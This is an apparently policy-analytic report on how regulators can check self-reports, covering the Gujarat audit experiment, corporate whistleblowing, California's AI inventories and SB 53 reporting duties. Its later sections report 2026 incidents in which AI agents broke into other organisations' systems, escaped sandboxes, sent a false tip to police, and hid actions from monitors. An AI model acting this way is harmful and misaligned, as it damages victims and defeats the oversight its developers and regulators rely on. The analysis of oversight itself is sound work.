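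Jessie McGill, a specialist at an association of nursing-home nurses, told Skilled Nursing News (*'Little Opportunity to Prepare'*, 2026) that a home's rate could worsen without any increase in falls. Hospitals may also code an injury wrongly, which the home has little control over. The new rates should become public in October 2027. If CMS also calculates the old measure for the same residents and months, the difference between the two will come entirely from the change of method.

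## Auditors, whistleblowers and follow-up questions

The supervisor of American nursing homes can check reported falls against hospital bills because another organisation happens to record the same injuries. Many supervisors have no such second record and cannot send inspectors. They can make the regulated party hire an auditor, encourage its employees to speak up, or ask it further questions about its report. Of the three, the use of paid auditors has been tested best, in a large randomised experiment in India.

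### Auditors who work for the plant

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced environmental audits because government inspections seemed to be failing. Plants likely to pollute heavily had to hire an audit firm every year. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured a fixed list of pollutants in the waste water and the boiler's chimney, and sent their report to the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The rules looked strict, since a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row and the board could revoke auditors' certificates for inaccurate reports.

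But the plant chose and paid the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit. Taking and analysing the samples at a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000 rupees. Some people in the trade told them that a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors cannot have taken all the readings they reported. The board thought the audits too unreliable to use for enforcement.

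The researchers and the board then ran a two-year experiment with all 473 plants subject to these audits around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They moved 233 plants, chosen at random, to a new system and left the other 240 in the old one. In the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days later. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their figures matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

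Near the end, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants in the old system. Auditors there had reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the legal limit for airborne particles, but the repeat readings put only 19% in that range. Auditors had reported 7% of plants above the limit, while the colleges found 59% above it.

These figures roughly show how little the board could learn from the old audits. Even if all of the 7% really were above the limit, auditors passed 52 of every 59 plants that broke it, so a clean audit had a likelihood ratio of at best 0.88. It lowered the chance that a plant was over the limit from 59% to about 56%. The colleges also found more very clean plants than the auditors had. Duflo and colleagues suggest that it costs an auditor less to write down a figure just under the limit than to document a very low one.

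### What changed when the plant stopped choosing

Across all the pollutants, auditors in the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit, compared with about 5% in the new system. Auditors still invented some readings under the new system. They placed 39% of plants just below the limit for particles, compared with 14% in the repeat readings.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked in both systems at once. These firms reported more violations at the plants that had not chosen them, so the new system did not work simply by attracting more honest auditors.

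The plants also polluted less under the new system. Duflo and colleagues surveyed 408 plants across both groups about six months after the last audits and found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the new system. Water pollution was 0.30 lower, while the difference in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The board saved its harshest penalties for extreme violations, so a plant slightly over the limit risked less from an honest audit. A few very high readings in the old system account for part of the estimated difference, which shrank to 0.11 when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings. However, they had good reason to think the high readings were real, because those plants had records of violations.

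Auditors reported 83% of readings within the limits under the old system and about 68% under the new one, so a supervisor who read only the audits would have wrongly concluded that the reform made plants dirtier.

The experiment cannot show which part of the reform mattered. Every plant in the new system got the assigned auditor, the central payment and the risk of a repeat reading together, and the sample was too small to test each one separately. The parts probably depend on one another. An assigned auditor can still take a bribe if nobody repeats the readings, and an auditor who wants the plant's business next year has a reason to be lenient even if the readings might be repeated. The bonus for accuracy began a year later than the rest, and the pollution that auditors reported in the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations just as it started. This suggests that the bonus had its own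 effect, but the evidence is weaker than a random comparison because something else may have changed at the same time.

The repeat readings were inspections, which is the main difficulty for a supervisor who cannot inspect. The board would need fewer of them than if it had to measure every plant itself, but someone still has to visit plants. The reform also did little about missing reports. Around three in ten plants sent no audit, with no significant difference between the two systems. Because auditors arranged their visits in advance and sampled at known points, a plant could switch on its filters for the day or release waste through a pipe that was not on the auditor's list.

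### Who exposed large corporate frauds

An employee may know about a problem that the company leaves out of its reports. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales traced who first exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, including Enron and WorldCom. They started from shareholder lawsuits, excluded those dismissed or settled for under $3 million, and read about 800 news articles per case. The company's own management revealed 64 of the alleged frauds, usually after a change of leadership or a financial crisis. Outsiders and employees exposed the other 152.

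| Who exposed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | about 14% |
| Regulators of the company's industry | 13% |
| News media | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 7% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
| Plaintiffs' lawyers | 3% |

The SEC, which polices company accounts, exposed about half as many frauds as regulators with other responsibilities. Industry regulators sometimes came across financial fraud while using their powers for another purpose. A supervisor may therefore learn more from another agency than from the reports it receives.

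The table probably understates the employees' role. For Enron, the researchers credited a regional edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee usually called the whistleblower, because the story was already breaking when she came forward. They also could not rule out that employees had secretly tipped off some of the journalists and analysts.

Of the employees who spoke up and gave their names, 82% said that they had lost their job, left under pressure or seen their duties change significantly as a result. Half of the auditors who exposed a client's fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with about 15% of those whose client's fraud came to light some other way. The Gujarat auditors' fear of losing business therefore seems reasonable in a much richer market too.

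Money seems to have encouraged employees to report fraud. Under the federal False Claims Act, a person who reports a fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. Such frauds are common in health care, where public insurance pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in that industry and 14% in the others. The gap could also mean that journalists and analysts found fewer frauds in health care, but it remained after Dyck and colleagues allowed for other differences between industries. Successful claimants in the sample received an average of $46.7 million each.

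The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave whistleblowers legal protection but no reward. The researchers found no sign that this protection led more employees to come forward, though they could observe only about two years under the law. Over the same period, auditors' share of exposures rose from 6% to 24%, after a new professional standard gave them more responsibility for detecting fraud.

### Why safety problems may be harder to expose

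These shares cover only frauds that somebody exposed. Employees exposed about 26 of them, but nobody knows how many employees knew of a fraud and kept quiet. The study therefore cannot show the chance of discovery, which is what matters to a firm deciding whether to hide a violation.

Short sellers and analysts, who together exposed more than a quarter of the 152 frauds, have little interest in a missed safety test. They study published accounts and can profit or build a career by finding false ones, but a neglected valve seldom appears in the accounts. Without these outsiders, fewer safety problems might come to light, though employees might expose a larger share of those that do. An employee who reports a skipped test may also get no reward, because the company has not necessarily taken money from the government.

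The most important difference between fraud and a safety problem is that somebody has to know about a fraud to commit it, whereas a safety problem can exist without anyone in the company noticing. An employee can reveal that nobody ran a test, but not what the test would have found. This limits what the whistleblower provisions in recent AI laws can achieve, since a developer's staff may not know everything a model can do.

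### California's answer of zero

Follow-up questions require the fewest resources of these substitutes, and a recent survey in California seems at first to show that they work well. A state law of October 2023 requires the California Department of Technology to inventory "high-risk automated decision systems" in state agencies every year. These systems assist or replace human judgement in decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect on people, such as those about housing, education, employment, credit, health care and criminal justice.

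The California Department of Technology asked 204 agencies for the first inventory, and 198 replied. None of the 198 reported a high-risk system, according to the department's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025).

CalMatters (2025), a non-profit news organisation, soon found reasons to doubt this. The state's prison department had replied that it had no such systems, although it used the COMPAS program to score prisoners' risk of committing new crimes. The employment department also said it had none. In late 2020 it had stopped unemployment payments to 1.1 million people after Thomson Reuters software scored their claims for fraud, and some 600,000 of those claims later proved legitimate. The department would not tell CalMatters whether it still used the software. Jonathan Porat, the technology department's chief technology officer, said of the agencies, "I only know what they report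 back up to us."

The second inventory came out in June 2026. The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026) lists six systems in use:

| Agency | System | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Prisons | COMPAS | Assessing prisoners' needs for rehabilitation |
| Prisons | California Static Risk Assessment | Predicting new arrests from a person's record |
| Prisons | Parole Violation and Disposition Tracking System | Recommending penalties for parole violations, and whether to end parole |
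| State university | Proctorio | Flagging possible cheating in online exams |
| State university | Turnitin | Flagging essays that AI may have written |
| Employment | Thomson Reuters fraud detection | Scoring unemployment claims for risk of fraud |

The inventory also lists a system being developed to check whether cannabis packaging appeals to children, and an abandoned trial of a language model to screen job applicants.

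Several of the six were not new. Johnson's *California Admits Using High-Risk AI* reports that the prison department had used COMPAS for at least a decade. State regulations require the department to use both COMPAS and the risk assessment. Prisoners with the highest score on the risk assessment cannot enter certain programmes that prepare people for release. An official could probably have challenged the department's first answer just by reading the regulations.

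Some of the first answers may have been honest. Unemployment benefits are not among the six areas named in the law, so the employment department's lawyers could have argued that its software did not count as high-risk. The technology department left such judgements to the agencies and, on its *Frequently Asked Questions* page, told anyone who needed help interpreting the law to contact their own legal counsel. But the same page lists software that recommends approving or denying benefits as an example of a high-risk system. The prison department had less room for argument, because criminal justice is one of the six areas.

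### Questions for the agencies that had already confessed

Johnson reports that the California Department of Technology found more systems this time because it evaluated the answers more thoroughly, met with agencies and questioned them. The inventory only partly supports this explanation. It describes interviews with agencies that had reported a high-risk system, but none with agencies that had reported nothing. Six agencies then withdrew all seven systems they had reported, with the department's agreement, so the interviews as described did more to shorten the list than to lengthen it.

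Most of the withdrawals look reasonable. For example, one system monitored computer networks for attacks, and two others supported research on traffic. But five of the six agencies explained, in almost the same words, that the system had no material effect on natural persons and produced no simplified output to assist or replace a human decision. These phrases come from the legal definition, so an agency could have used them whether its case was good or poor.

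Something else must have led the prison department, the employment department and the university to report systems they had left out before. The technology department sent detailed instructions and let agencies add systems after the deadline, which may have helped. Press coverage may have helped too. CalMatters had named COMPAS and the Thomson Reuters software a year earlier, and both are on the new list. An agency that repeated its answer of zero would have known that reporters were likely to notice. The members of the League's Mandates Commission also learned more from their questions in Geneva when they had outside information, and California's experience is weak evidence that questions work without it.

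Of the 175 agencies that sent in a survey, 165 never reported a high-risk system, and the inventory does not describe any check on their answers. The law exempts the courts, the legislature and the University of California, and does not cover local governments or school districts. Johnson notes that the inventory leaves out several trials of generative AI in state government, an assistant for state employees called Poppy, and the state university's contract for ChatGPT. Some of these may not meet the definition of high-risk, since an assistant that drafts documents does not necessarily influence decisions about people, but the public has to rely on the agencies' own judgment about that.

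### What each substitute can catch

| | False statements | Omissions | Problems the reporter has not noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor | Often, if somebody else chooses, pays and checks the auditor | Only among the things the auditor has to examine | Yes, if the auditor takes new measurements |
| Whistleblower | Yes, if an employee knows and is willing to speak | Yes, on the same condition | Rarely, though an employee can reveal that nobody looked |
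| Follow-up question | Mainly when the supervisor has other information | Yes, if the supervisor also questions those who reported nothing | Only if answering requires new work or showing the old |

The wording of a question matters a great deal when the reporter has not noticed a problem. A supervisor who asks "Is this correct?" will usually get a yes both from a liar and from an honest reporter who has made a mistake. Boeing's factory in Portland confirmed its mistaken chromium figures when federal officials asked about them, but the error came to light because Oregon had required the calculations.

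Combining the methods can help. In the invented example of 1,000 firms, 140 of the 900 that filed clean reports were unsound. Suppose 90 of these know about their problem and hide it, while 50 have never tested for it. Suppose also that the supervisor can pay for 180 independent audits, each with a three-in-four chance of finding a problem where one exists. If the supervisor chooses among the 900 firms at random, the auditors will visit about 28 unsound firms and find problems at about 21.

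Now suppose the supervisor first asks all 900 firms for the date and results of their last test. Of the 50 unsound firms that never tested, 40 admit it, as do 120 sound firms. The 90 firms with something to hide send false results. If auditors visit the 160 firms that admitted having no test and 20 others chosen at random, they will find problems at about 32 firms instead of 21.

But audits of the 90 dishonest firms drop from about 18 to about two. Their chance of being discovered falls from 15% to 2%, and other firms learn that they are more likely to be audited if they answer honestly than if they lie. To avoid this, the supervisor has to reserve a good share of the audits for firms whose answers look satisfactory.

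## What frontier AI developers must report to governments

Since January 2026, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has required the largest AI developers to report to the state's Office of Emergency Services on the dangers of using their own models internally. The act does not give the office any power to inspect.

### Who has to report

Under the act, a frontier model is a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or begun to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up with revenues of $400 million that trained a frontier model would have to report serious incidents, but only large developers must file regular reports on internal use.

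Each company has to work out for itself whether the act covers it, and outsiders seldom know how much computing power a training run used. From 2027 the California Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions that determine coverage, and consider whether anyone other than the developer could verify that a company is covered. When the same department asked state agencies about their high-risk systems, the agencies at first reported none.

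The main duties concern "catastrophic risk". The act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
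- carry out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The words "single incident" exclude large losses that build up over many smaller incidents. If a model carried out 1,000 separate thefts of $2 million each, the damage would total $2 billion, but no one theft would come near the limit.

### The summary of internal risks

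A large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The framework has to cover ten subjects, including tests for dangerous capabilities, protection of unreleased models from theft, and the risk that a model used internally will get around the company's oversight. The company chooses what to promise on each subject, which gives lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague. If the company promises a monthly test and skips one, it has broken the law, but the same lapse probably would not break the law if it had promised only "regular" testing.

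When a developer releases a model, it must also publish a report on it, and a large developer's report must summarise its risk assessments and their results. This duty applies only when a company makes a model available to others, so a company could use a powerful model for a year to write its software and train its next model without publishing anything about it.

For such a model, the internal-use summary is the only regular report to the state. The developer must send the Office of Emergency Services "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that it chooses and communicates to the office in writing.

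The clause covers "any" assessment but does not itself require one, so that obligation has to come from the developer's own framework. A company that commits in its framework to quarterly assessments will have four to summarise each year, while one that commits to an assessment only when a model reaches a new level of capability may have one or none. The act does not specify the summary's length or contents, or require the developer to attach the assessment. It also gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to prescribe the contents, a power the ILO's Governing Body had in 1919.

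The act sets no minimum for the summary, so a developer might send two sentences saying that it assessed its internal use under its framework and found the risk acceptably low. A court might think this too thin to count as a summary. The best-run and worst-run companies could both truthfully send those sentences, so receiving them would have a likelihood ratio close to 1 and would barely help a supervisor tell the companies apart.

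Under the act, the office "shall review" the incident reports that developers submit, but nobody has to read their internal-use summaries. The office's yearly public report will also cover only incidents. Officials may well read every summary closely, but the UN sub-commission left governments' human rights reports unread in the 1960s, which is a reason to put the duty in writing.

### Which incidents count

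All frontier developers, large or not, must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes the state's online portal, which also accepts incident reports from the public, though the office may choose whether to review those.

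The definition is much narrower than the name suggests. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and two kinds of event that cause death or bodily injury: unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) and loss of control of a model. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. Applied to some invented events, the definition gives these results:

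| Event | Reportable? |
|---|---|
| A thief copies a model's weights and nobody is hurt | No |
| A thief copies the weights and uses the model in an attack that injures someone | Yes |
| A company's AI agents break into another firm's servers and do $50 million of damage, without deceiving their developer | No |
| A model hides its actions from the company's monitors during ordinary work, materially increasing catastrophic risk | Yes |
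| A model does the same in a test designed to provoke it | No |

Several of the best-known AI incidents of 2026 resemble the third row. A state that counted only critical safety incidents might receive no reports even in a year with many break-ins by AI agents.

The deadline runs from when the developer discovers an incident, so a developer that monitors its agents poorly may never have to report. The last reportable event in the table is especially hard to discover, because the model is hiding it. On the form, the developer gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether internal use was involved. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to.

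### What California can check

SB 53 does not authorise the Office of Emergency Services to visit a developer, test a model or demand the assessment behind a summary. The office can ask questions, but the act does not oblige the developer to answer them. Developers may also redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must explain any redaction and keep the full version for five years, but the act does not provide for the office to see it.

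The Attorney General can sue, and a lawsuit would normally give the state access to internal documents. The act also preserves the state's other legal powers and remedies, so the Attorney General could use general powers to investigate. But both steps require someone to suspect a violation first. ARI, an advocacy group that favours stronger AI rules, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has "no systematic way to verify compliance" and that enforcement will depend on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions.

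The California Legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. It would have required developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, and the Attorney General could have obtained the auditor's unredacted report on request.

### The price of a false report

SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and forbids large developers from making them about whether they are following their frameworks. The ban does not apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. This exception protects honest mistakes, but it may also protect a company that did not know about a danger because it ran few tests, unless a court finds its ignorance unreasonable.

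The maximum penalty for a false statement, a missing report or a breach of the company's own framework is $1 million per violation. Even the smallest company in the "large" category takes in about $1.4 million a day. At a 10% chance of discovery, the expected fine is at most $100,000 per violation, and postponing a major release could cost a company far more. Four false quarterly summaries might count as four violations. A company caught lying could also lose customers or face other lawsuits, which probably deters a large developer more than the fine does.

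Discovery depends heavily on employees, and the act protects some of them. A developer may not punish a "covered employee" for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a violation or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. If the employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to each person who uses it and share the disclosures with directors every quarter.

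But covered employees are only those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who notices that agents can switch off a monitor may not qualify, though an older California law protects employees more generally when they report violations. The act offers no reward, and American corporate fraud cases showed little sign that protection alone led more employees to come forward.

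Outside groups cannot do much to check what developers report, because the incident reports, internal-use summaries and employees' reports are all exempt from the state's public records law. The Legislature reasoned that publishing them could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. That is a fair concern for a document that explains how a model evaded its monitors, but the exemption also prevents outside groups from writing shadow reports on the summaries. From January 2027 the office will publish anonymised, combined figures on incidents each year, but readers will not be able to use them to compare one company's reports with another's.

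### New York, Illinois and the European Union

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, groups the laws of California, New York and Illinois together because they all concern transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules. The European Union's AI Act goes further in checking what companies send.

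| Law | What developers report, and when | Who can check |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Summaries of internal-use assessments every three months or on the developer's own schedule; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | No power of inspection in the act; the Attorney General can sue |
| New York, RAISE Act (in force January 2027) | Safety framework; incidents within 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services oversees developers; the Attorney General can sue |
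| Illinois, SB 315 | Safety framework; incidents | Independent auditors, from 2028 |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | A report on each of the most powerful models by the time it goes on the market, with later updates; serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The European Commission, which can demand documents and evaluate models itself |

Companies can voluntarily follow the Code of Practice to show that they are complying with the AI Act. Its shortest reporting deadlines are two days for an incident that seriously disrupts critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights. California would not require companies to report a theft of weights that hurt nobody.

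The Commission has been able to use its enforcement powers since August 2026. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, it may evaluate a model if the documents it requested are insufficient, or if it is investigating EU-wide risks. It can appoint independent experts and require access to the model, including its source code. The EU appointed a group of 60 independent experts in June 2026, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026).

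Companies that report to the Commission therefore know that someone may check the report against the model. But European reports centre on models that companies place on the EU market, while California's summaries specifically cover companies' internal use of models, before and after release.

The maximum penalties also differ. New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU's is 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million, and even a 10% chance of being discovered and fined that amount would make concealment cost €60 million on average.

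### What a useful internal-use report would contain

California's law leaves the content of the summary to the developer, so an official who wanted to learn from it would have to persuade companies to send more than the act specifies. The most useful details are those that a badly run company could not copy from a well-run one without lying. Almost any developer could write the sentences in the middle column of this table.

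| Subject | Uninformative | Informative |
|---|---|---|
| Models | "We use advanced models internally" | Every model in use, including unreleased ones, and the date its use began |
| Permissions | "Access controls are in place" | Which systems agents can change without a person's approval, such as training code or the monitors themselves |
| Tests | "We found the risk to be low" | Each test, its date and result, and the result that would have counted as a failure |
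| Monitoring | "We monitor our agents" | The share of agents' work that the monitors cover, and the share that staff read |
| Problems | "No critical safety incidents occurred" | The number of attempts to get around controls, including harmless ones, under a fixed definition |

Reports need to give the number of incidents found together with the share of sessions reviewed. One developer might review a random 5% of its agents' sessions and find two attempts to get around its controls, while another of the same size reviews every session and finds ten. The second developer's report looks worse, but the first probably had about 40 attempts. A supervisor who reacted only to the counts would encourage companies to review fewer sessions.

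The summary should also indicate how much of the company's research its models now do, because a mistake by a model that trains other models can spread to them. A state panel has recommended that developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. That figure would be easier to check than a judgment about risk, because the company can take it from its computing records without interpreting them.

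Test results are hard to interpret even when a company reports them all. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to know whether results mean much outside the settings in which researchers tested the model. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, adds that results become less accurate when researchers test several agents working together instead of a single model. Internal use often involves many agents, so a supervisor needs to know whether the company tested one model alone or the whole system its staff use.

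### Two laws on auditors

In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws that prepare for outside checks of AI companies without requiring any. The first (reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to decide how to designate "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI models. The law explicitly does not require any developer to hire one.

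A verifier may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. It therefore cannot receive a bonus for a favourable report, but it may still hope for a contract the next year. Each verifier must report annually to the agency and the Legislature on its methods and on changes in its governance or funding. The report does not have to include what the verifier found at the companies it assessed.

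The second law concerns auditors who check whether companies' AI controls comply with state law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must open a public register of these auditors by January 2029, after which only registered auditors may do this work. A registered auditor may not audit a company if a financial or business interest could reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's independence. It also may not seek a job with the company during the audit. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct, and the agency can investigate and remove the auditor from the register. The auditor gives its report to the audited company.

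Newsom soon decided that this timetable was too slow. After alarm about AI agents that broke into other organisations' systems, he issued an executive order directing state agencies to draft new safety rules and reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed in 2024 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). In it, he also told agencies to speed up the two new laws and asked a group of experts to recommend further changes.

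Later that month, six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a document with President Trump in which they promised, among other things, to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. NPR describes these steps as voluntary and notes that evaluators have no uniform rules and less power than the companies they assess.

### The November proposals

California released the experts' recommendations on 18 November 2026. Under them, companies would have to undergo independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Outside verifiers could therefore examine a model that a company was using internally but had not released. They would have sufficient access to the models and would give state regulators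 their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays an Anadolu Agency report.

The state would license the verifiers and could revoke the licence of any that lost its independence or competence. The report also suggests that officials consider assigning verifiers to companies instead of letting companies hire their own. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers so that the work continues. METR gains nothing from admitting this, so the statement deserves some weight.

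Assigned auditors in Gujarat were far more truthful, but they were also paid centrally and readings were repeated, so California's proposal might achieve less if it adopted assignment alone. Companies would apparently still pay their auditors, since the report suggests adding a surcharge to those fees.

Another recommendation would cut the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. Officials would hear sooner and might still be able to limit the damage, but the first reports would probably contain more mistakes, so the state would also need to require updates. The 48 hours would still start only when the company discovered the incident. The panel's advice to expand incident reporting could matter more, if it leads the Legislature to include events that have not yet hurt anyone. The panel also wants to protect contractors and former employees who report dangers.

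None of this is binding. Legislators can introduce new bills when they return on 7 December. Newsom will soon leave office, and his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work with legislators to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law". The shutdown authority would let officials halt a dangerous model if its developer refused to act. But they would need to know about the danger in time, and without outside verification they would still rely mainly on the developer to tell them.

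### The case for trusting first

Supporters of SB 53 describe its method as "trust but verify", an approach that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) set out before the law passed. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue that policymakers who regulate before they have enough evidence may entrench rules that do not work, while those who wait for it may leave people exposed to serious harm. Companies have much of the relevant expertise, so the state lets them design their own precautions and disclose the supporting evidence. Later laws can draw on these disclosures.

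This is a good argument for starting with reports, but it is less convincing as a description of SB 53. The authors write that the approach empowers government bodies to verify companies' claims, yet the act does not give the Office of Emergency Services the means to do so. They acknowledge that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. If the first reports are uninformative, legislators will have little evidence for writing the next law, and they may mistake a series of clean reports for evidence that no further law is needed.

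### Cost, secrecy and scarce experts

Outside checks cost little relative to the revenues of the companies concerned. METR's inquiry into an attack by OpenAI's agents used about $400,000 of computing credits, according to The Next Web. OpenAI supplied the credits free, and the investigators used a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. That sum is less than 0.1% of annual revenue for a company with revenues of $500 million, but few non-profits could afford many such inquiries. The Government Operations Agency expected the 2025 version of the auditor register to cost it $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025).

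Deciding who should pay for evaluations is harder than deciding how much to pay. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators, because safety claims now rest on tests that companies run themselves or buy from firms they choose. With central funding, evaluators would not have to fear losing a client, but developers would still control access to their models unless the law gave evaluators a right of access.

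Developers also have reason to worry about leaks. A full assessment may describe weaknesses in a company's security or explain how to get dangerous help from a model, and each extra copy could be stolen. This is a stronger objection to publishing an assessment than to letting a few officials read it. SB 53 already requires the Office of Emergency Services to restrict internal-use reports to staff with a specific need to know. The state could extend that rule to verifiers' findings, or let officials read the most sensitive material at the company without taking copies.

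The lack of agreed methods is a more serious problem. Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called the register of auditors "premature" when she testified against an earlier version of the bill, according to Citizen Portal. She argued that the field has no objective standards for judging an auditor's work, so a register could lend credibility to poor audits. Her organisation represents businesses that might have to pay for audits, but supporters of more outside assessment raise a similar concern. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says it remains "notoriously difficult" to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

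Even without a perfect test of danger, an auditor can check a company's records to establish whether it ran the tests it reported, whether it left out bad results and whether its monitors were switched on. These ordinary checks would catch many false or selective reports, but they would not reveal a dangerous ability that neither the company nor the auditor knew how to test for.

Even this work needs people who understand the systems, and most of them work for the developers. Hatheway (2026) writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that nearly 70% of people with new doctorates in AI go straight into the private sector, and that academics who remain often rely on companies for computing power. Since co-writing the Carnegie report, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar has joined Anthropic and Michael Chen has gone to the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the developers'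 reports. Dean Ball, an adviser on the report, has joined OpenAI.

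## What AI developers' reports revealed in 2026

In SB 53's first year, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic, the makers of ChatGPT and Claude, repeatedly got into other organisations' computer systems without permission. An agent is an AI model that carries out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. California keeps the developers' reports under the law secret, so outsiders cannot compare them with these incidents. But outsiders can trace how each incident became known, and as far as they can tell, none came to light through such a report.

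### Six incidents

| Incident | Happened | Developer noticed | Government told | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations | From April | By 30 July | – | Anthropic published it on 30 July |
| OpenAI's agents make unauthorised edits to Wikimedia sites | Around May | – | – | Wikimedia, the victim, disclosed it |
| An OpenAI agent opens non-public files on Australia's Medicare statistics portal | June | – | After 84 days | OpenAI notified the Australian government |
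| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Week of 20 July | Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed it on 16 July |
| An Anthropic model sends a false murder tip to a Philadelphia website | July | 28 September | 7 October | Anthropic notified the police |
| OpenAI's agents behave unexpectedly on US government websites | By September | During a review | By late September | OpenAI published it in late September |

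Dashes mark dates missing from the accounts named below.

Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI models, detected the July attack and stopped it without OpenAI's help. It published an account on 16 July describing more than 17,000 automated actions, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 states that the company traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July. The company announced this the next day, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A spokesperson said that week that OpenAI had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities. An official who read Hugging Face's account would have learned of the break-in four days before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible.

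Anthropic's disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's announcement and covered tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. The timing suggests that the Hugging Face case led Anthropic either to look through its old tests and find breaches it had missed for months, or to disclose breaches it had known about but not published.

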